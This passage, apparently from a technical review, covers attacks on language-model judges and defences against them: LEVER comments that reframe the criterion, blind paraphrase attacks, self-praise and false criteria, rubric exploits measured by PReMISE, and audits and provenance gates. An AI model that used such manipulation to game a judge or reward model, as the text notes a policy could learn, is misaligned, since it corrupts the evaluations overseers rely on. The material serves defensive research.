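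Such comments change neither the facts nor the question, so the correct decision stays the same. In one case, Jev rated the sentiment of a sarcastic film review on a scale from 0 to 4. When two comments presented an insult in the review as praise, the rating rose from 0.50 (negative) to 2.01 (neutral).

The attack, LEVER, changed 75 of 216 correct decisions (34.7%). A separate model checked the comments and found no added facts or other violations in 65 of the 75 cases. JevOut, an earlier attack that may add facts, changed 125 of 221 decisions, but in 99 of those cases it added facts that could have made the new decision right. Only 24 passed the same check. LEVER worked best on questions about long stories, which call for an overall judgement. Reframing the criterion was the most effective approach and accounted for 62% of the successes that needed only one comment. False criteria are therefore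 also a problem for judges that write no justification.

The defence, called the Provenance Gate, divides the added text into entries from authorised sources, A, and entries from everyone else, U. With record s and question q, it works as follows:

1. The software asks for a decision based on s, A and U.
2. It removes U and asks for a decision based on s and A.
3. It returns the second decision. If the two differ, it reports that outside text tried to change the result.
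4. If the authorised entries changed the decision, the judge also says whether they changed the facts or the rule for deciding. Rule changes go to a person.

U cannot affect the second decision, so an attacker gains nothing by adapting the comments. The gate blocked all 75 attacks that had succeeded against Jev, while four prompt-based defences blocked 41% to 57%. When LEVER could adapt to those four defences, they reduced its success by only 24% to 38%.

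The perfect result follows from the design, because those 75 cases had no authorised entries. The gate therefore ignored the comments and fell back on Jev's original decision, except in one borderline case, which was referred to a person. A more informative test checked whether real updates from authorised sources still took effect. They all did with Jev, but with the smallest model the gate wrongly held back 45.5% of them. The gate needs at most one extra call to the judge.

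This design also depends on correct labels. An attacker who can write in the record or who controls an authorised source can bypass it. It also ignores outside comments that point out genuine mistakes, unless an authorised reviewer takes them up.

For many judges, the bigger obstacle is that the candidate is both the untrusted text and the text to be assessed. Software can separate an agent's logged clicks from its commentary, or a paper from the comments on it, but a judge has to read an essay to grade it. In the boiling-water example, software could withhold the sentence about the physics teacher only if something first identified it as self-assessment, and an attacker can disguise such sentences.

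### Checking claims and answers

A judge can also check what the candidate claims. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* recommends supplementing judges with fact checks, tests that run the submitted code, and symbolic checks for mathematics. For contracts, *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* recommends comparing each answer with the passage it cites. These checks work without recognising an attack, as long as the evidence contradicts the claim and the candidate couldn't alter the evidence.

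That second condition can fail. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) studies tools that attack a computer system to find its weaknesses and then decide from the system's response whether the attack worked. The server can forge that response, which is a problem for fixed rules as well as for language-model judges.

Counterfactual evaluation checks the judge instead of the claim. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, presented it at the IJCNLP-AACL conference in December 2025. It applies when the judge has a reference answer, for instance "Salt Lake City" for the host of the 2002 Winter Olympics:

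1. The judge compares the candidate with the true reference. If the candidate fails, it is wrong and the process ends.
2. If it passes, the judge compares it with a deliberately false reference, such as "penguin".
3. A candidate that now fails counts as correct, because the verdict depended on the reference. A candidate that passes both times counts as an attack.

The method targets what Liu, Kondo and colleagues call blind attacks, in which someone writes a response without using the true answer and the verdict doesn't depend on that answer. For a question q, a response y and any two references a₁ and a₂, this means

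P(pass | q, y, a₁) = P(pass | q, y, a₂)

It was tested on 600 questions, each with a correct answer, a wrong answer and a blind attack that repeated the question in slightly different words.

| Judge | Attacks accepted, one judgement | Attacks accepted, both judgements | Correct answers flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.2% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
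| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.8% | 21.2% | 2.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.7% | 44.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.2% | 5.5% | 62.5% |

The method needs a judge that can follow the false premise. Llama-3.1-8B accepted few attacks after the second judgement, but it also flagged most of the correct answers.

The prompts make the results for the stronger judges look better than they are. The first prompt tells the judge to pass a response that "aligns with the question", which a reworded question does. This may explain why o1 accepted nearly all the attacks. The second prompt tells the judge to pass a paraphrase of the question, so the experiment mainly shows that strong judges can recognise a type of attack that the prompt describes. Master keys also contain no answer and might be detectable in the same way, but Liu, Kondo and colleagues did not test them.

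Counterfactual evaluation detects manipulation only in responses written independently of the true answer. Suppose a candidate gives a nearly correct date and adds a false claim that persuades the judge to overlook the error. The response passes against the true date and fails against a false reference such as "penguin", so the method labels it correct. The method also has no obvious equivalent for essays without a reference answer. A false reference can also happen to resemble the true one, so the researchers suggest using several.

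### Training judges on attacks

Developers can add manipulated candidates with correct labels to a judge's training data, as Zhao and colleagues did with truncated answers for Master-RM. This adds no computation when the judge is in use, but it requires access to the model's weights and a supply of realistic attacks. The training also has to match the attack. For example, SecAlign's training against injected commands gave only partial protection against false criteria.

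A newer model may resist known attacks without special training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on 471 problems with strings that had fooled earlier judges. The model accepted one string on 1.5% of the problems, another on 0.4%, and the rest on none. A low acceptance rate on known strings is only a minimum requirement for a judge.

### Several judges

*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* combines verdicts in two common ways, by asking one judge repeatedly and by asking a panel of smaller judges. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of fooling each of three judges. If their mistakes are independent, it fools at least two of them with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%. If the same attacks fool all three, the rate stays at 30%. If each judge has a 60% chance of being wrong and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote raises the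 error rate to 64.8%.

Repeating one judge removes only its random errors. In *Gaming the Judge*, repetition helped more against a confident style than against invented progress. Confident wording raised GPT-4o's wrong passes by about 23% in relative terms with 4 votes, and by about 15% with 32. A larger reasoning budget helped against invented progress, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's wrong passes by about 36% in relative terms with 1,000 reasoning tokens, and by about 22% with 8,000.

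A panel of different models can correct more than random errors, but the models may share weaknesses. Wang, Chi and Jiang ran LEVER separately on Jev and on strands, a small open model. Of the 82 cases that both models had first decided correctly, LEVER fooled Jev on 25, and strands on 23 of those 25. If the models' weaknesses were independent, the expected overlap would be about 17. This suggests that the same cases are hard for both models. It doesn't show that one text would fool both, because LEVER wrote different comments for each.

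A panel requires one call per judge for every candidate, and it can still fail if all the judges read the same false claim and none can check it. Adding other kinds of defence may help, but *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* found that even its combination of defences did not fully solve the problem.

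## How can a judge be held to its rubric, and how can that be tested?

Filters and provenance checks limit how a candidate can influence the judge. A developer can also leave the judge less to decide, which helps against both rubric drift and manipulation. The main ways are to keep the rubric's text unchanged, ask about one criterion at a time, require quotations, allow "not determined" as an answer, and calculate the verdict in ordinary code. None of these guarantees that the judge will score a criterion correctly.

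### Leaving the judge less to decide

A developer can keep the rubric's wording constant by saving it under a version number and giving the judge the same text for every candidate. Software can also store a hash of the rubric, a short code that changes whenever the text does, with each verdict, so that any edit can be detected. The judge can still interpret the same words differently from one candidate to the next.

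Judging one criterion per call prevents the criteria in a rubric from interfering with each other. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe this as a common set-up for open-ended tasks. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding research papers, also scores each dimension separately so that one odd score doesn't affect the others. However, this may not improve accuracy, since Rao and Callison-Burch rarely found a clear difference between judging criteria separately and judging the whole rubric at once.

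What the developer splits up also matters. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026), judges compared answers with a reference. When completeness mattered, splitting the answer into claims and checking each one worked worse than a single overall judgement, probably because checking claims can't reveal what the answer leaves out. Splitting the reference and checking whether the answer covered each part was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the overall judgement on one dataset, and used about 28% more tokens. The labels came from the references, which favours splitting the reference. On 60 items that one person labelled less strictly, splitting the answer did slightly better than the overall judgement.

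Requiring a quotation for each finding stops the judge from relying on text that doesn't exist, if software checks the quotations. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) accepts some of its judges' scores only after checking that the actions and quotations they cite appear in the agent's record. A check like this would have caught the Python experience that a model invented for the supermarket cashier. But a genuine quotation may not support the finding. In the boiling-water example, the judge could quote the sentence about the physics teacher word for word as evidence of accuracy. The judge also has nothing to quote when the fault is an omission.

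A "not determined" option lets the judge report a gap in the rubric or the evidence instead of filling it, but judges don't use it enough. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave four judges claims with conflicting evidence and allowed them to answer "conflicting", but they often took a side anyway. Having them break down the evidence first corrected 24 of 44, 20 of 45, 30 of 72 and 14 of 32 such mistakes for the four judges. Part of the improvement came from using the "conflicting" label more freely. In one count, 17 unjustified one-sided verdicts disappeared, but 11 unjustified "conflicting" labels appeared.

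Calculating the verdict in code stops the judge from changing the weights. In the boiling-water example, a professional tone could no longer raise the total directly, but it could still raise the accuracy score. Code can also enforce rules that weights can't express, such as failing every answer with an accuracy score below 5. When the rubric doesn't specify exact weights, code can test every weighting it permits, as in identified-first evaluation.

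### RULERS

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* combines several of these ideas in a method called RULERS:

1. A language model converts a human rubric into a list of traits, 20 checklist items, descriptions of the score boundaries and rules for evidence. Software saves and hashes the result, and the judge uses it unchanged for every candidate.
2. Software numbers the candidate's sentences and paragraphs. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and provides quotations for software to check.
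3. Code combines the marks into trait scores. A regression fitted to 200 texts with human scores converts these into a final score, and another adjustment matches the distribution of the human scores.

Suppose a trait has five items, each worth up to 2 points, and the judge marks them 2, 2, 1, 0 and 1. The total is 6 out of 10, or 0.6, which converts to 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. The evidence required depends on the item. A grammar mistake requires a quoted sentence, while a judgement about tone requires representative passages. When no quotation can settle an item, the judge lowers its confidence or flags the text for a person to review.

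The table shows how well GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with human scores. The measure corrects for chance and penalises large errors more heavily, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Texts | One overall score | One overall score, adjusted to human scores | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| Essays by English learners | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
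| Text generated from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

Adjusting the ordinary judge's scores to fit human scores closed between a third and just over half of the gap. The remaining gap was well beyond the margin of error for the two sets of essays, but not for the other two sets. The comparison also favours RULERS because its regression uses several trait scores, while the ordinary judge gives only one score.

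Removing the quotation checks lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05, and letting the judge reinterpret the raw rubric each time lowered it by 0.02 to 0.07. Several of these drops are smaller than their standard errors, although agreement fell in every comparison.

Locking the checklist makes scoring more consistent but doesn't make the checklist correct. When GPT-4o converted the summary rubric into a checklist three times, the number of items that needed a sentence-level quotation averaged 11.7 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Locking therefore preserves one of several possible versions, along with any flaws in the original rubric.

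RULERS also has two aims that can conflict, following the written rubric and matching human scores. Its last stage learns weights from human scores instead of taking them from the rubric. This can correct a judge that applies the rubric more strictly than human raters do, but it also copies any unwritten habits those raters had. A developer who cares more about the written rubric could stop at the trait scores and apply stated weights. The experiments used older judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models, and did not include manipulated candidates.

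### Faults in the rubric itself

A judge held to a bad rubric gives consistently bad verdicts. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) developed a taxonomy of nine rubric faults from expert criticism of 85 rubrics. Most of the examples below are adapted from theirs.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | The summary must be "clear", with no explanation of what counts |
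| Ungrounded verification | Invoice totals must be correct, but the judge has no answer key |
| Bundled requirements | One item covers clarity, accuracy and concision together |
| Missing criteria | The task asks for a subject line, but no criterion covers it |
| Rigidity | Code must use one library when others would work as well |
| Redundancy | Separate points for clear writing, clear prose and readable text |
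| Hackability | Points for listing ten advantages, relevant or not |
| Misalignment | A haiku must include academic citations |
| Miscalibrated weights | Five points for the right filename, one for the right decision |

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) applies the taxonomy to medical benchmarks and also lists rubrics that give almost the same score to answers of very different quality.

To test whether measurements could identify these faults, Aich and colleagues planted them in copies of 60 expert-written rubrics. A classifier using 17 measures, such as how essential the criteria were and how much they overlapped, identified the right fault out of eight 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison favored the classifier, which used each measure's change from the undamaged original, while Opus was given only the damaged copy. A team with a new rubric has no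 undamaged original, so it couldn't calculate those changes.

Opus also recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A model asked to look for faults is therefore likely to report some even in a sound rubric, which may help explain why repeated model reviews made the security checklists so much stricter.

The ninth fault, miscalibrated weights, can't be detected by reading the criteria alone, and code that applies the weights exactly won't correct it. In 10 of 48 expert rubrics, the criteria with more points tended to be those a panel considered less essential. The panel was five expert roles played by GPT-5.5, so the disagreement was between human experts and a model, and the model may have been wrong. On average across the rubrics, a response could fail one criterion that the panel considered essential and still keep 95% of the points.

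### Attacking and repairing a rubric

*PReMISE* measures how easily a response can exploit a rubric's wording. An attacking model reads one criterion and writes a response that should score well on it while violating its purpose. The judge scores the response from 0 to 10. Another model, which sees neither the attack strategy nor the score, decides whether the response violates the criterion's purpose. The verified fool rate is the share of attempts that score at least 7 and are confirmed as violations.

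The rubrics came from human preferences. A model compared 1,000 pairs of answers and listed the qualities that distinguished them, and an automated process merged thousands of suggestions into 20 criteria. The researchers then tried two repairs. One rewrites criteria that attacks have exploited, for instance by capping the score when something essential is missing or stating what not to reward. The other keeps only the criteria on which the answer people preferred usually scores higher.

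| Version of the rubric | Verified fool rate | Agreement between judges | Accuracy on human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4% | 0.531 | 65.0% |
| Rewritten, with a limit on lost agreement | 36.0% | 0.519 | 64.9% |
| Rewritten without that limit | 29.9% | 0.488 | 64.8% |
| Criteria reselected to fit preferences | 43.2% | 0.499 | 68.6% |

The lower fool rate and the higher accuracy came from different versions of the rubric. Rewriting it did not improve accuracy, and reselecting the criteria helped only slightly against attacks. The accuracy gain mostly brought the rubric level with existing methods, which scored between 67.5% and 68.7%.

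Agreement between judges was a poor indicator of how exploitable a rubric was. Two rubrics from other methods had similar agreement (0.558 and 0.582) but different fool rates (51.7% and 33.0%). Several judges can agree on a score because the same wording misleads them all.

The fool rates are rough estimates. When the checking model reported a violation, a majority of three people agreed only 72.7% of the time, and the model may have missed other violations. The rates also depend on the attacking model, and a stronger one might find more exploits.

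### An audit in order

A team can test a finished judge by changing one thing at a time:

1. Run the judge several times on the same candidates.
2. Reword the rubric without changing its meaning.
3. Reverse the scale and convert the scores back.
4. For a pairwise judge, swap the candidates.
5. Add irrelevant self-praise to bad candidates.
6. Add a false criterion to bad candidates.
7. Compare the verdicts with human labels.

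The repeat runs come first because they show how many verdicts change by chance, and any later change has to alter more verdicts than that to count as an effect. The first four tests need no labels. For the next two, the team can make bad candidates by planting mistakes in good ones. Human labels usually cost the most, so it makes sense to fix any problems the cheaper tests reveal before collecting many labels.

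**Repeat runs and swapped candidates.** Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks, with about 541,000 judgments in total. They recommend at least three runs with caching switched off, since a cached judgment would be the same every time. They also found that a consistent judge can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it favoured one position about 69% of the time when every pair appeared in both orders.

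Tests that swap the order of the answers should include difficult cases. Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice after a swap on 7.7% of the human-preference pairs in MT-Bench, but on 25.3% of the pairs in JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify the correct answer. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) combines both answer orders with three rubrics and five judges. This produces 30 verdicts per item and can show which individual verdicts are fragile. However, one rubric is deliberately stricter than the standard one, so a verdict that changes under it may be correct.

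The log should also record every verdict that the software couldn't read and the result it entered instead. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts this as part of reliability. If unreadable verdicts default to "fail", for example, the judge looks stricter than it is.

**Reworded rubrics and reversed scales.** Counting changed scores is the simplest way to test a rewording. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, presented at ICML 2026, offers a more detailed diagnosis. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates students' ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here it separates the quality of a text from the way the judge scores under each version of the prompt. The probability that version p leads to a score of at least k for text j is

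P(Y_pj ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

θ_j is the text's estimated quality, β_pk is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving at least k, and α_p is how sharply the judge distinguishes texts around that point. If α is 2 and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5, a text with quality 0.5 has a 50% chance of getting at least a 4, and one with quality 1.5 has an 88% chance.

One study tested seven judges with the original prompt and with versions that added typos, line breaks or synonyms. A judge had to meet two conditions before it was compared with people. The range of quality that received the same score had to vary by less than 10% between prompt versions, and at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality had to come from real differences between texts rather than estimation error. No judge met both conditions in every case. GPT-4o met them for the relevance, consistency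 and fluency of news summaries but failed on coherence, where the range varied by 29%.

The two conditions need different fixes. Detailed instructions helped mainly with the first, and moving from a three-point to a five-point scale helped mainly with the second. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further improvement.

The first measure doesn't change if a new wording makes the judge exactly one point stricter on every text, because the same texts still share a score and only the thresholds move. A team should therefore compare the raw scores too. It should also compare the results of a reversed scale with those of repeat runs, as Kim and colleagues did.

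Tests for self-praise and false criteria both need a control, such as a neutral sentence of the same length. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a baseline matters. It presents an open-source tool from RAND, a research organisation, that changes an answer's layout, wording or length and checks whether the judge still gives the expected score. Dev, Sloan and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more damage than paraphrasing. On student essays, judges gave the expected score only 35.0% to 52.5% of the time after layout changes. But they gave it only 37.5% of the time on unaltered copies, so the essay results don't show that layout caused the errors.

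The tool also makes changes that should alter the verdict. These are needed because a judge that passes everything would look perfectly stable in the first four tests. In one experiment, judges had to notice violations inserted into 16 agent records. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11, and three other models caught 14 each. With so few records, the 95% intervals for these detection rates are roughly 44–86% and 64–97%, which overlap too much to rank the models. People had to correct 14 of the 16 altered records before use, so a team should read model-made test cases before trusting them.

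Dev and colleagues also noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning often contradicted its score, and they replaced the model in that experiment. An audit of the scores alone would not have revealed these contradictions.

**Human labels.** Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is, because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

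Here p_o is how often the judge's verdicts match the labels, and p_e is how often they would match by chance. If two labels are equally common, a judge that guesses agrees half the time and has a κ of 0. Norman and colleagues obtained these results, with the reasoning models' reasoning switched off:

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench κ | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
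| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 81.2% | 0.606 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% | 0.283 |

Llama 3.3 70B looked about as good as the others on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench it agreed with the labels about two-thirds of the time, which is less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A team therefore needs labels for the kind of task its judge will do.

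Chance can explain only part of the gap of 34 to 41 points between agreement and κ on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance. With three equally common labels, agreement of 84.9% would give a κ of (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77, well above Gemini's 0.511. The agreement figures leave out pairs that people called ties, and the κ values apparently include them, so the two cover different pairs. The JudgeBench figures better illustrate the correction for chance.

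Perfect agreement may also be an unreasonable target. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, two human reviewers agreed on 89.6% of 852 judgements (κ = 0.75). A single model judgement agreed with a reviewer 89.9% of the time on average (κ = 0.74). A judge with a κ of 0.74 could be about as good as a second reviewer on one task and clearly worse on another, so the team should have at least two people label some of the same cases.

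### A worked example

Suppose a team has 200 answers that experts have confirmed are bad. The judge passes 20 of them, a false positive rate of 10%. The team adds a short passage to each answer claiming that the answer meets the rubric, then runs the judge again. The original 20 still pass, and so do 36 of the 180 that had failed.

The false positive rate is now 56/200 = 28%, and the judgment flip rate is 36/180 = 20%. The standard error of the flip rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 180) ≈ 0.03, so its 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) is about 14% to 26%.

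The team also needs to know how many of the 180 would have passed anyway. If only 4 pass when it adds a neutral sentence of the same length, neither chance nor extra length can plausibly explain the 36 passes. The team can then conclude that this judge, with this version of the rubric, passes many more bad answers of this kind when they include a claim that they are good. It should not use the judge as a training reward without safeguards, because a policy could learn to add the same claim.

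The share of passed answers that are bad in practice depends on how many bad answers the judge receives, so the result alone doesn't show it. The last two columns give this share, assuming that the judge also passes 90% of good answers and that every bad answer includes the added claim.

| 1,000 answers | Without the claim | With the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad, 900 good | 10 of 820 (1%) | 28 of 838 (3%) |
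| 900 bad, 100 good | 90 of 180 (50%) | 252 of 342 (74%) |

The team also can't treat 26% as the worst case. The interval describes the uncertainty from testing only 180 answers with one kind of added text, and a different claim or a policy that keeps trying new ones could succeed more often. If the 200 answers came from only 20 questions, mistakes on the same question would probably occur together, and the correct interval would be wider.

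The flip rate doesn't explain why the 36 answers passed, either, so the team should read the judge's justifications and criterion scores. If the justifications repeat the answers' claims as facts, calculating the total in code won't help, because the criterion scores are already wrong. If those scores stayed the same and only the overall verdict rose, that calculation would solve the problem.

Suppose the team then adds a warning to the judge's prompt, and 18 of the 180 answers pass instead of 36. The team should test the new prompt on fresh bad answers, because it wrote the warning after seeing these 180. It should also test the prompt on good answers, because a judge that failed everything would have a flip rate of zero.
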